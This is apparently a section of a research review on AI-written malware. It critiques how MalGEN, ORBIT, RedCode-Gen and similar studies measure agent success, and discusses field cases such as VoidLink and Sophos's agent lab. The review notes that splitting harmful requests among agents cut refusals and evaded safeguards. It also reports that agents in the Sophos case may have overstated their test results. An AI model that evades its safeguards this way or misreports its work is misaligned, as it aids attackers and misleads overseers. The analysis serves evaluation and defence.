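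*An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems* (Donato, Hagar-Dent and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5 working alone with a multi-agent pipeline, using the written requirements of 12 real Java projects. The pipeline planned the work, assigned tasks to agents and passed a summary of finished code from one agent to the next. A second version added a reviewer, which compared the code with the requirements and could send it back up to ten times.

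The researchers measured the share of classes, the units that make up a Java program, that compiled straight after generation. GPT-5 alone reached 31%, the plain pipeline 22% and the pipeline with a reviewer 40%. Like MalGEN, the plain pipeline has planning and coding but no review of the result. It did worse than GPT-5 alone while using about 3.5 to 5 times as many tokens. The pipeline with a reviewer used about 3 to 4 times as many tokens as GPT-5 alone. The researchers ran each arrangement five times but averaged the results, so GPT-5 alone was never given the extra tokens for a second attempt.

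The 40% may also overstate how well the version with a reviewer performs. Its classes were on average about a third to half as long as those GPT-5 wrote alone, and a short class has fewer places for an error. Length can't fully explain the result, since the plain pipeline's classes were also shorter than the single model's yet compiled less often. Donato and colleagues treat the output as a skeleton for developers to complete, and compiling is not evidence that a class does its job.

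A plain pipeline helped in MalGEN and hurt in this study. GPT-5 is far stronger than MalGEN's models, and weaker models may gain more from dividing the work, for reasons given in the previous section. But the studies also differ in the size of the programs and in what they count as success, so we can't attribute the contrast to the models alone.

Removing a role tests whether it contributes more directly than comparing whole arrangements, which is what *PACE* and MalGEN do. *ExecuGraph* (2026) reports the results of removing single components from a multi-agent system for writing harmless programs. The complete system passed 76.7% of its runs, as did the versions missing only the reviewer or only the optimiser. The version without the planner passed 80.0%. Each version with a missing component had only two trials on a small set of problems, so the 3.3-point difference is well within chance.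 The test can't show that planning is useless, but it provides no evidence that the planner caused this system's results.

MalGEN tests planning, separate coding and integration only as a package, so even if the package beat an equal-budget baseline, the result would not show which part mattered.

### The choice of model

The highest score in MalGEN's comparison is 81.25%, for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in the pipeline. The same model scored 52.50% alone, so the pipeline added about 29 points. Comparing 81.25% with the single-agent average of 30.31% would overstate the pipeline's gain at about 51 points, because about 22 of those points come from choosing a better model.

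Working alone, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B beat six of the seven other models working in the pipeline. Only DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scored higher, at 52.92%, and the difference of 0.42 points is one setting in 240. Someone who only wanted more executable files could have gained about as much by switching to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as by building the pipeline around most of the other models.

Model size was a poor predictor of performance. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, the smallest of the eight, did better than CodeGemma-7B and CodeLlama-7B in both arrangements. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, from the same family as the best model, was the second worst. Eight models from five families are too few to explain why some did better, and the averages depend heavily on which models were included. Without Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, for instance, the single-agent average falls from 30.31% to 27.1% and the pipeline's from 50.89% to 46.5%.

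Saha and Shukla rightly compared each model with its own baseline, so differences between models cannot explain the gains. Comparisons between studies can mislead. If one team reports 80% with a pipeline and another reports 50% with a single agent, and they used different models, the 30-point difference is almost no evidence of what the pipeline adds.

The same problem affects any forecast. If a much stronger model already succeeded in 90% of the settings alone, a pipeline could add at most 10 points, not the 20 or so that MalGEN's results might suggest. Differences in ability would also be hard to measure with executable rates near the ceiling, so evaluators would need harder tasks or a stricter measure of success.

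### Being able and being willing

A model can fail to produce a malicious program because it lacks the capability or because it refuses. Developers train many models to refuse harmful requests and add other safeguards. A study that counts only finished programs can't distinguish refusal from lack of capability.

As a harmless example, suppose an office assistant has instructions not to handle payroll files, and someone tests it on payroll calculations. It scores zero, although it can add up salaries as well as it adds up sales. If its employer removes the instruction, its score rises even though its ability hasn't changed.

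Let w be the chance that the system goes ahead with a task, and c the chance that it succeeds once it does. The score is then

S = w × c

A single agent that attempts half of its tasks and succeeds at 80% of those scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. A pipeline that attempts 90% and succeeds at 70% of those scores 63%. The pipeline scores higher because it attempts more tasks, even though it succeeds at a smaller share of them.

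Saha and Shukla left out closed models for a reason connected with w. They explain in a footnote that these models often restrict responses to potentially malicious instructions. Leaving them out is practical for a project that needs sample files, but many of the strongest models are closed, so the study offers no evidence of how well they could do the task. Including them would not have solved the problem unless refusals were separated from failures, because a low score could have meant either.

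Open models can refuse too, so using them doesn't remove willingness from the comparison either. Saha and Shukla don't report any refusals, and none of their five failure categories is for refusals. If a model answered a request with an explanation instead of code, the attempt might have been counted as a syntax failure. There may have been few such cases or none, but without a count, we can't rule out that some of the single agents' failures were refusals and that the pipeline's gain was partly a change in w.

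### What ORBIT found about misuse

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that such a change can happen. ORBIT is a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems. Its misuse tests measure whether a system carries out harmful requests from users. One set contains 100 harmful web-browser tasks, such as writing an email to persuade someone to share private information. Each model attempted these tasks as a single agent and as a team in which a central coordinator directed specialists.

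The team made a clear difference for one model. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B completed 17% of the harmful tasks alone and 36% in the team, an increase of 19 percentage points with a 95% interval from 7 to 31. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 3% in both arrangements. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0% to 5%, but the intervals overlap, so the increase isn't clear.

Qwen3-235B completed 95.6% of harmless browser tasks alone and 94.2% in the team. If the team had made it better at using a browser, it should have done better on these tasks too. Its score alone left little room for improvement, so the comparison can't rule out a small gain in ability on harder tasks, but it gives no evidence of one.

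The refusals account for nearly all of the change. Hagag and colleagues recorded a planning refusal when no agent took or planned any step towards the harmful goal. Qwen3-235B had planning refusals in 58% of the tasks alone and in 14% in the team. That leaves 42 tasks that it began alone, of which it completed 17, and 86 that the team began, of which it completed 36:

17 / 42 ≈ 40%

36 / 86 ≈ 42%

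Once work had begun, the success rate was practically the same. In the formula, w rose from 0.42 to 0.86 while c hardly changed. This breakdown goes a step beyond the published figures, and the tasks that only the team began may have been easier or harder than the others. The label "planning refusal" would also cover an agent that got stuck at the start without explicitly refusing. But about 95% of harmless tasks were completed, so getting stuck is unlikely to explain a planning refusal rate of 58%.

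Safeguards can be less likely to recognise a harmful request once it has been divided. If a pipeline scores higher on harmful tasks, an evaluator should therefore consider whether it evaded safeguards before concluding that it is more skilled. Both findings may matter to a policy official, but they call for different responses. A more capable system changes what attackers could achieve, whereas the developer may be able to repair a weak safeguard.

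Rankings of models have the same problem. As single agents, Llama 70B completed 27% of the harmful browser tasks, Qwen3-235B 17%, GPT-5.4 3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 none. These scores don't show that Llama 70B is the best of the four at using a browser. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused during planning in 99% of the tasks, so its score is almost no evidence of how well it could carry them out.

ORBIT also includes RedCode-Gen, 160 programming tasks that ask for malicious functions. A coordinated team running on OpenAI's GPT-4o had a success rate of 11.2%, by a scoring method that the next section examines. When the researchers added an instruction to refuse malicious code, the rate fell to 0%, with a 95% interval up to 2.3%. It also fell to 0% when they replaced the instruction with a separate model that monitored the agents' actions and blocked suspicious ones.

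The instruction changed what the agents agreed to do, and the monitor changed what the system let them finish, but neither removed any programming knowledge from GPT-4o. A misuse score can therefore drop to zero because a safeguard works, even though the model's ability is unchanged. The safeguards may have reduced performance on harmless programming tasks, where the team completed 48% without them, 38% with the instruction and 44% with the monitor. With 50 tasks in each condition, differences of this size could be chance.

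The RedCode-Gen results have no single-agent arm. They show how two safeguards affected one team, but not whether the team was more or less successful than GPT-4o would have been alone. Without that comparison, the 11.2% is not evidence that multi-agent systems are good at writing malware.

Hagag and colleagues are also modest about the browser result, which they present as a demonstration of what ORBIT can test, not as a general finding. A language model judged the outcomes and agreed with a human grader on 91 of 100 sampled outcomes. The effect for Qwen3-235B is large enough that it is hard to dismiss as a judging error, but it comes from one model on one set of tasks. A team of equals without a coordinator completed 22% of the tasks, which is not clearly different from the single agent's 17%.

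### The comparison a sound study would need

A study that claims a benefit from dividing the work should use the same model in every arrangement and run several comparisons on the same objectives.

| Comparison | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Pipeline against one agent with one attempt | The total difference, whatever its cause |
| Pipeline against one agent with the same budget and varied attempts | Whether dividing the work adds anything beyond more computation |
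| Complete pipeline against versions without one of its roles | Which part of the division matters |
| All of these on harmless objectives as well | Whether a gain lies in programming ability or in willingness |

MalGEN lacks a comparison with a single agent given the same budget. Researchers should fix the budget before they see any results and count every token, including the instructions and code that agents pass to one another. If the pipeline checks its work with an outside tool, the single agent needs the same tool. Both arrangements should also get equally detailed information about the task. MalGEN's developer component receives a sub-task and details of its surroundings, whereas Saha and Shukla say only that the single agent receives the description of the behaviour.

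Testing at one token budget is not enough. In Tran and Kiela's tests, the pipeline led at 100 thinking tokens but not at 500, so a study that used only one of these budgets would have missed the change. A malware study could choose a low, a middle and a high budget and report the results for all three, whether or not the pipeline performs better.

Researchers should also report how much effort went into designing the pipeline. If they try many arrangements and publish the best, part of its lead is luck. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a choice among 20 arrangements with no real advantage. Picking a winner without accounting for the search led to a false claim of a gain in 24.6% of cases, compared with 2.0% under a stricter procedure. A team that spent months on its pipeline and an afternoon on its baseline has a similar problem, even if the final runs had equal budgets.

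Sample size also matters, because a fair comparison usually leaves a smaller difference to detect. Near a success rate of 50%, two arrangements with 1,920 independent runs each can be told apart if their success rates differ by slightly more than 3 percentage points. If only the 120 objectives count as independent, the difference must be closer to 13 points. Comparing the arrangements objective by objective reduces the uncertainty. Adding new objectives also reduces it, and helps more than repeating the old ones with more models.

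The harmless objectives should resemble the malicious ones in length, number of steps and the operations they require. For example, a program that steals a user's documents could be paired with one that backs them up to the user's own server. Researchers should count refusals separately for each set, and report both the overall success rate and the rate among attempts that were not refused.

If the pipeline beats the equal-budget agent by about the same margin on harmless and malicious objectives, that is good evidence that dividing the work improves programming. If it wins only on the malicious ones, and refusals fall at the same time, the result shows a weakness in safeguards. If it wins on neither, MalGEN's 20-point gain probably came from its budget. A team can use the harmless objectives alone to test whether the division helps with programming and which roles contribute. It can therefore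 run that half first and find out whether there is any gain left to explain before it generates any malicious files.

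## Judging what the generated programs can do

MalGEN's pipeline produced an executable file in about half of its settings, 977 in all. Saha and Shukla conclude that these files show multi-stage malicious behaviour and that existing defences often miss them. Those are separate claims, and neither follows from the pipeline having produced a file.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What MalGEN offers |
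|---|---|---|
| The program runs | It starts on a clean computer and doesn't crash | 977 files, which the researchers ran in a sandbox |
| It does what its makers asked for | Checks for each part of the request, fixed in advance | Labels for observed behaviour, with no comparison to the request |
| It would cause harm on a realistic system | Measured damage on an isolated copy of an ordinary computer or network | None |
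| Defences miss it | Tests of normally installed products on samples known to work, with harmless programs for comparison | VirusTotal scans and seven classifiers |
| It gives an attacker something new | A comparison with what attackers achieve without it | None |

A harmless backup program illustrates the first three. If it copies one folder and crashes at the next, it runs but doesn't do its job. If it copies every folder on the programmer's machine, it does its job there but may still fail on an office computer where the user has no permission to read half the folders.

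Evidence for a stronger claim does not prove the weaker ones. For example, a broken program can pass every antivirus engine because it does nothing. The fifth claim also doesn't depend on the fourth, because a program that every engine recognises can still help an attacker whose victims have no protection.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) already publishes rules on this for professional testers of security products. *The Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2018) makes testers responsible for taking reasonable care to check whether each sample is malicious, innocent or invalid. According to *Suggested Methods* (2018), a tester should ideally confirm that a sample works, meaning that it shows malicious activity. *Issues Involved in the “Creation” of Samples for Testing* (2016) treats samples made for a test as raising additional issues. One difference is that a newly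 generated file, unlike most malware from real attacks, has no history of doing harm.

MalGEN provides no evidence on the third claim because Saha and Shukla ran the programs without a network connection, which was a sensible precaution. They used sandboxes and reset them after each run. They give reconnaissance, persistence and exfiltration (sending data out) as a typical sequence for their 120 objectives. Exfiltration cannot succeed without a network, and they suggest that the lack of outside infrastructure explains why it appeared less often in the results. We don't know whether the programs would have completed that step, but a closed network containing invented documents and a dummy server could have tested it.

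### What the behaviour labels record

The main evidence for malicious behaviour is a count of ATT&CK labels. The median program from each of the eight models showed eight to ten techniques across four or five tactics, and every program showed at least three tactics. Discovery and defence evasion were the most common tactics.

MITRE's own researchers warn against inferring intent from such labels alone. In *Ambiguous Techniques*, Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar (2025) call an ATT&CK technique ambiguous when its observable features are not enough to determine intent. Looking up a computer's network settings is one example. They note that discovery activity is common on ordinary networks and hard to classify as normal or hostile.

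Context can resolve some of the ambiguity. Feffer and colleagues describe three sources of context: outside intelligence about likely attackers, other techniques that occur around the same time, and the details of the action itself (who did what, when and where). MalGEN's results include some context of the second kind. The best argument for Saha and Shukla's interpretation is that a program that combines several tactics is more suspicious than one that only reads the system's details.

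But a count of tactics omits how the actions are connected. A backup tool may also read system details, list files, copy them to another computer and arrange to start whenever the user logs in. Feffer and colleagues recommend linking actions that depend on the success of earlier ones to recognise a specific campaign or tool. In a testbed, that would mean recording whether the program sent the same file it had found. A sandbox also has no real user who could have agreed to the copying, so it can't be used to establish consent.

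*Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) examines which records a defender needs to tell the two apart. It rates sources of log data on six measures, including how precise the data is and whether it helps to establish intent. A study that saves only the final labels discards most of this information, and nobody can recover it without running the programs again.

The label counts don't follow programming ability either. CodeLlama-7B had the lowest executable rate of the eight models and a limited range of techniques, yet it had the largest share of programs with six or more tactics, above 25%. This share counts only programs that survived the pipeline, so it may reflect which objectives the model happened to complete.

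Saha and Shukla also used MalXCap, a tool from their earlier work that predicts a program's capabilities from its recorded behaviour. It predicted scanning in 67.3% of the programs and file-encrypting ransomware in 32.7%. These totals would be more informative alongside the requested behaviours. Suppose 30 of 100 harmless programs were supposed to compress files, and a tool reports compression in 30. The totals match even if the tool picked the wrong 30, or if the wrong programs compress files. The researchers knew all 120 objectives, so they could have counted how often a requested behaviour appeared and how often an unrequested one did. Those counts would have been direct evidence for the second claim.

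### The missing benign control

Harmless programs also trigger ATT&CK labels. *RADAR* (2022), a study of network traffic, found many such labels in its benign dataset. By far the most frequent techniques there were checking the system's time and using an unusual network port, and both were also among the most frequent in the malicious datasets.

MalGEN's minimum of three tactics per program is therefore a reason for caution. The programs had different objectives, came from models of differing quality, and probably didn't all work properly, yet none showed fewer than three tactics, possibly because all 977 went through the same kind of packaging. A packaged program typically has to unpack itself and locate its own files when it starts, and an analysis tool may label those operations as tactics. If a harmless program from the same builder also showed three tactics, only one or two of the median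 four or five would come from the malicious code.

Saha and Shukla don't describe making any harmless programs with their pipeline, so the size of this effect is unknown. They trained their classifiers on recordings of benign programs, but the recordings came from public datasets and can't be used to measure the effect of MalGEN's packaging.

Two controls would answer the question. The first is a trivial program, such as one that prints a greeting, packaged the same way to measure what the packaging alone triggers. The second is a set of useful programs, such as a photo sorter, a backup tool and an office inventory, that the same models write through the same pipeline. Researchers would run and scan both controls alongside the malicious set and report the labels and alarms for all three.

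The same controls are needed to interpret antivirus alarms. In MalGEN, at least one engine flags about 54% of the malicious programs. If at least one engine also flagged 2% of harmless programs made in the same way, the alarms would mostly be due to something specific to the malicious programs. If that figure were 50%, the alarms would mostly be due to the packaging, and a flag would be poor evidence of malice.

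Informal reports suggest that b is above zero for PyInstaller, a tool MalGEN used to package Python programs. Barker (2023), in *Trojan detected in 5.13?*, explained that harmless applications built with PyInstaller may set off alarms because people have also used it to distribute malware. On a Python forum, Col91D (2024), in *Pyinstaller*, reported the same problem with a program that only printed a greeting. These two posts show that false alarms occur, but not how often.

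A larger example shows how much a control can change the assessment of a detector. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detection tools on malicious "skills", the add-on packages of instructions and code that extend coding agents, and on 4,000 matched benign skills. Some tools caught a high share of the malicious skills and would have looked excellent without the benign set, but they also raised many false alarms, in the worst case on 3,979 of the 4,000 benign skills.

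### RedCode-Gen and later ways of checking success

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to score the second claim. Its RedCode-Gen dataset has 160 tasks, which ORBIT reuses, with 20 in each of eight malware categories. Each task describes a program for the model to write in Python. The researchers scored whether the model responded with code, whether the code was correct, and whether antivirus engines on VirusTotal classified it as malicious.

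RedCode-Gen measured correctness by checking that the code would execute and having GPT-4 score it from 0, for a refusal, to 5, for code that was complete and sufficient. The researchers chose this method partly because tests of individual functions are hard to write for open-ended software such as malware. "Correct" therefore means that the code executed and that a language model found every requested component when reading it, but nobody established that each component worked.

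The agents in the study could also see the judge's score and comments while revising their code. DeepSeekCoder's accuracy was 49.4% as a plain model and 79.4% as an agent. Refusals fell by only 10 points, which can't explain the whole 30-point increase. Yet the share of its programs that VirusTotal engines flagged stayed at 4.4%. The agent may have written better programs, or it may have become better at satisfying that judge. Scoring the programs with a second judge, whose feedback the agent never saw, would help to distinguish these explanations.

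Hagag and colleagues reported an 11.2% success rate for a GPT-4o team, while Guo, Liu and colleagues reported 72.5% for a GPT-4o agent on the same tasks. The gap is too large to treat either figure as a fixed property of the model. Different scaffolds, refusals, model versions or judging standards could each have contributed to it.

RedCode-Gen's weaknesses are common in the field. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed 13 collections of malicious programming requests, including RedCode. Young and Moody found no human baselines for calibrating the AI judges and concluded that refusal rates from different collections measure different things. None of the 13 reported Fleiss' kappa or a similar statistic for agreement on refusal labels.

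Such a statistic corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each accept 90% of programs. If they decided at random, they would still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, which sounds high, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Newer benchmarks avoid many of these problems by checking the result of an action instead of asking a model to read code. *PACEbench* (2025) hides a freshly generated value where an agent can reach it only by completing the task, and gives credit only if the agent submits that value. An evaluator could test a backup program in the same way by putting a random number in a file and looking for it in the copy.

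*AgentCyberRange* (2026) also checks the agent's method, and gives no credit for exploiting a flaw other than the one in the task. *EvoRiskBench* (2026) collects its own record of events and of the system's final state, and doesn't count a promise or an attempt as success. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) uses deterministic checks that the agent can't see, which avoids the feedback problem in RedCode-Gen.

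Checking the tasks before testing any agent would also improve the evaluation. For *Your Harness is Not Secure* (2025), three experts independently turned each attack goal into concrete steps and reproduced them in a sandbox first, so an agent's failure is unlikely to be due to an impossible or ambiguous task. MalGEN has no comparable check for its 120 objectives, and those that need a network probably aren't achievable in its sandbox.

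Most of these benchmarks test what an agent does in a prepared environment, where each task has one defined result. A stand-alone program made from an open description is harder to check. MalSkillBench comes closest, since it included a generated sample only after the declared behaviour was observed in a sandbox. It verified 3,214 samples this way, more than three times as many as MalGEN produced, so the size of a collection does not justify skipping this step. For MalGEN, someone would have to write checks for 120 objectives, which is laborious but only needs to be done once.

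### No alarm on VirusTotal

MalGEN's 45.71% undetected rate on VirusTotal is the average of the rates for the eight models, which range from 43% to 48%. Counting all the programs together gives almost the same rate, 447 of 977.

An unflagged program may be evasive, broken or harmless. Saha and Shukla reject the harmless explanation, arguing that the ATT&CK labels establish malicious behaviour. But they report labels and antivirus verdicts separately, so readers can't tell from the published results whether the 447 unflagged programs worked as well as the 530 flagged ones. If broken programs are more likely to go undetected, the undetected share among working malware could be well below 45.71%.

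An "undetected" result also means only that an engine has no opinion about the file, according to Google Threat Intelligence's *File Analyses*, which documents the format of these results. Files that an engine classifies as safe are labelled "harmless", and other categories cover engines that ran out of time, failed or couldn't analyse that type of file. VirusTotal's *results reports* likewise separates "undetected" from cases in which an engine gave no verdict. Saha and Shukla sensibly calculated detection rates from the engines that reported on each sample, but these rates still count engines with no opinion as misses.

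Some of the published detection figures are hard to reconcile. For StarCoder-3B, 57 of 118 programs had no detections, yet the reported median was 3.5. If that median covered all 118 programs, only two of the 61 flagged programs could have had three or fewer detections, which is implausible because most programs in the study had between zero and five. The medians probably cover only flagged programs, though Saha and Shukla don't say so. If so, the typical program had fewer detections than the reported medians.

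VirusTotal advises against using its service to compare antivirus products. Its page *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?* explains that its engines are command-line versions, which may lack protections that the desktop products have, such as a firewall or monitoring of what a program does once it starts. The service also mixes products for personal computers with products that guard the edge of a company's network, where developers can tolerate more false alarms. VirusTotal adds that antivirus companies often set their engines to be stricter on the service than in the products they sell. A scan can therefore understate or overstate the protection that customers get.

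A computer normally runs one antivirus product, whereas VirusTotal combines more than 75 engines. The average engine detected under 5% of MalGEN's programs, so the 45.71% figure makes the defences look better than a single engine's results would. A study of protection on working computers needs to install the products themselves and run validated samples against each one.

Verdicts also change over time. In *Maat* (2020), a study of Android apps, almost 85% of the apps had at least one engine change its verdict between two scan dates, and 23.4% had at least three changes. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) describes earlier research in which labels took time to settle as companies corrected missed detections. It also cites a study that scanned 14,000 malware samples daily for over a year and found that engines widely copied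 each other's labels. Five alarms may therefore represent fewer than five independent judgements, and a program that raises no alarm on the first day may still be detected in the following month. Uploading a program can also change later results, because VirusTotal forwards missed malware to antivirus companies. VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* avoids sharing files but provides no antivirus verdicts.

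The choice of samples can matter more than any of this. Guo, Jia and colleagues found that VirusTotal's recall, the share of malicious items it flagged, varied by 66.3 percentage points depending on which part of their data they used. When they used only skills collected from public sources, VirusTotal rose from near the bottom of their ranking to the top. Those samples were unusually alike, with 81% coming from two accounts. The share of samples that go undetected applies only to the collection and date tested, so MalGEN's figure can't be generalised to AI-written malware as a whole.

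RedCode and MalGEN draw opposite conclusions from low detection. In RedCode-Gen, engines flagged at most 5.6% of any model's programs, and Guo, Liu and colleagues inferred that AI-written malware was much less malicious than malware written by people. In MalGEN, Saha and Shukla inferred that defences have gaps. The two teams submitted different kinds of file, so their detection rates aren't comparable. But either inference could be right for either study, and only testing whether the programs work could decide between them.

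### The classifiers and their unexplained precision

Saha and Shukla also tested detectors that judge a program by its behaviour. They trained seven standard classifiers on public recordings of equal numbers of benign and malicious programs, holding back a fifth of the recordings for testing. Accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.94 on the held-back recordings and between 0.65 and 0.78 on the generated programs. They take this as confirmation that the generated programs are malicious and behave differently from the programs the classifiers were trained on.

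The published figures don't fit a test on malicious programs alone. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

If every program in a test is malicious, there can be no false alarms, so precision must be 1. Accuracy must also equal recall, since the only possible error is missing a malicious program. Yet Saha and Shukla report precision between 0.67 and 0.80, and accuracy that differs from recall for every classifier. They don't explain either result.

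The classifiers' scores fit a test set in which about half of the programs were benign. The best classifier, XGBoost, had a recall of 0.76, a precision of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.78. With 100 malicious and 100 benign programs, it would detect 76 of the malicious ones. A precision of 0.80 would then mean 95 alarms in total, 19 of them false. It would correctly classify 76 malicious and 81 benign programs, or 157 of 200, which is an accuracy of 0.785. The scores of the other six classifiers also imply that about half of the programs were malicious.

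If that reconstruction is right, the classifier raised about 19 false alarms per 100 benign programs on the second test, compared with about five on the known data, where its recall was 0.93 and its precision 0.95. If the benign programs had come from the same source in both tests, the rate should have stayed near five. The rise would suggest that the classifier also had trouble with the new benign programs. The fall in accuracy would then be partly due to unfamiliar programs in general, and would be weaker evidence that the malware's behaviour was new. An error in calculating or reporting the figures is also possible. Saha and Shukla could resolve the question by publishing how many malicious and benign programs were in the test and how many of each the classifier identified correctly.

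Even taken at face value, an alarm from these classifiers doesn't prove that a program is malicious, for the same reason that an antivirus alarm doesn't. The alarm would be stronger evidence if harmless programs from the same pipeline rarely triggered one.

### One hundred attempts

Suppose a pipeline makes 100 attempts and researchers test each claim about them separately. The number of attempts that pass can shrink quickly between the first claim and the last.

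| Step | Programs left | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | |
| The program runs | 50 | 50% |
| It does what its makers asked for | 30 | 60% |
| It causes harm on a realistic computer | 20 | 67% |
| It gets past that computer's protection | 5 | 25% |
| It gives an attacker something new | 1 | 20% |

Every step looks moderately successful, but together they leave one program in 100:

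0.50 × 0.60 × 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.20 ≈ 0.01

Now suppose the researchers skip the middle steps and scan all 50 runnable programs on VirusTotal, where 23 go undetected. Of these, 12 fail at their intended task, 3 complete it but cause no harm on a realistic computer, and 8 are harmful. The researchers could truthfully report that 46% of the runnable programs went undetected, close to MalGEN's figure, even though only 8 of the 100 attempts produced a harmful program that the scan missed.

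The last step needs an uplift study whose control group works without the pipeline but still has search engines, public tools and ordinary chatbots. A program that is new to a detector can still save an attacker no effort if something equally useful was already available. Neither MalGEN nor RedCode-Gen includes such a comparison.

One useful program in 100 isn't necessarily reassuring. If attempts are independent and easy to repeat, another 100 at the same rate would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of producing at least one more. The attacker would still have to identify the useful program, which takes skill and time that the success rate doesn't measure. The 1% estimate is also very uncertain, because one success in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. Precisely estimating how many programs reach the top of the scale therefore takes many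 more attempts than counting executables.

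## Comparing laboratory results with attacks seen in the field

Some attackers already divide work among AI agents. By November 2026, security companies had described criminals and suspected spies who ran agent frameworks during real break-ins, and at least one developer who gave agents separate roles in building malware. In most of these cases the agents carried out attacks, whereas MalGEN writes programs to order. The cases also have no baseline, because investigators can't rerun an attack to see how the same person would have done without the agents.

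### VoidLink

VoidLink, a large modular malware framework, is the closest field counterpart to a malware-writing pipeline. Check Point Research at first took it for the work of an advanced group with many developers (*VoidLink*, 2026). But the developer had left a server directory open, and the files in it included source code and a work plan for three teams. The earliest version of the plan covered 20 weeks, and the whole project was meant to take more than 30. A test record dated 4 December 2025, one week after that version, described a working program of more than 88,000 lines.

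Check Point observed the files, their dates and a very close match between the code and the plan's coding rules. It inferred that a language model had written the plan and most of the code, and that "likely" a single person had directed it. The inference about the model is well supported, though the investigators didn't have the developer's full conversation with the model. They also gave the recovered plan to a model in the same programming environment, and it began to produce code that resembled VoidLink's. This makes their account more plausible, but the trial started from a finished plan, so it didn't test whether a model could have designed VoidLink with as little help.

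The developer did much of the work, supplying a small existing codebase and notes on the architecture. In the workflow that Check Point reconstructed, a person also handled testing, integration and changes to the specification, the stages that held back the pipelines in the earlier sections.

VoidLink's plan set out three teams, but Check Point describes an AI assistant working through that plan, and its report does not establish that three groups of agents did so. VoidLink is therefore good evidence that an attacker found it useful to break the work into parts, but it provides almost no evidence that several agents did better than one.

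The 30-week estimate comes from a plan that a model wrote, and nobody measured how long a human team would have needed, so dividing it by one week doesn't show that AI made the work 30 times as fast. The line count also comes from the project's own records, and it measures volume. Check Point's judgement that the engineering was of a high standard is better evidence of quality, because its analysts examined the code. Their report covers how VoidLink was developed and describes no attack on a victim, so it doesn't establish what the framework would achieve against a defended network.

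### The agents in the Sophos case

*Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, published by the security company Sophos in June 2026, describes a more literal division of labour. Sophos says an attacker set up a laboratory of virtual machines to develop malware and test it against three security products. One agent did the core work and set rules for the others, a second ran the tests, and the rest had supporting jobs such as writing documentation. Unlike MalGEN, the system fed test results back into development.

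The agents' reports showed a high failure rate at first and almost universal success after several rounds of revision. Sophos found that the laboratory's documented output did not necessarily support the final claim, and it could not explain the discrepancy. Records may have been missing, the tests may have been faulty, or the agents may have overstated their results. Whatever the reason, anyone who read only the agents' summaries would have overestimated what the attacker had achieved. A research team runs the same risk if it relies on success rates generated by its own pipeline.

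People directed the work throughout. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* describes a cycle that relied on human review at each turn, and Sophos says that AI mainly coordinated tasks and supported experiments. The part of the system that looked most autonomous, a panel for exploring a victim's network, chose its next step from a fixed set of actions, without using a language model to reason.

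Sophos links the development work to known ransomware and data-theft operations, which makes it more than an experiment. The investigators inferred this link, and the case report doesn't give their evidence. In its wider annual review, Sophos (2026) concluded that the tools and techniques were familiar but the speed of development and testing was "materially different". That is believable, but the case report gives no timings, with or without agents, so readers can't use it to work out how large the difference was.

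### Agents inside real break-ins

In November 2025, Anthropic described a campaign known as GTG-1002. According to the summary in The Signal's *Google* (2026), Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's technology to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

Anthropic's account of the campaign warrants caution. The company had a good view of what the hackers asked its model to do, but a much poorer one of what happened inside the victims' networks. It also sells the model, so a report that the model can run attacks is also a claim about how capable its product is. And state hackers might have succeeded against a few of the 30 targets without AI. The campaign is reasonable evidence that a well-resourced group thought agents worth trying, but much weaker evidence that the agents improved the results.

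A year later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks. Several groups had adopted open-source frameworks published for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes these frameworks as sets of agents with specific tasks and a common objective. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google's analysts thought that the speed and scale of break-ins had changed but the methods had not. They added that the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch.

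Google also said that it had, for the first time, seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities without human involvement. Its evidence was an exposed server with a multi-agent framework that turned newly released security updates into attacks on systems that had not yet installed them. The server also held data stolen from victims, and a comment in a configuration file described the setup as a "pilot".

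It is less clear whether the framework obtained that data. Kelli Vanderlee, one of the report's writers, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*) that the attackers had used language models for every step up to gaining unauthorised access to organisations. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google does not explicitly connect the stolen data to any attack the framework produced, or say how many organisations were harmed. Vanderlee may know more than Google published. The published evidence shows that the automation existed and ran, but not how often it succeeded. "No human in the loop" also applies only to the individual attack, since somebody still had to build the system and connect it to the models.

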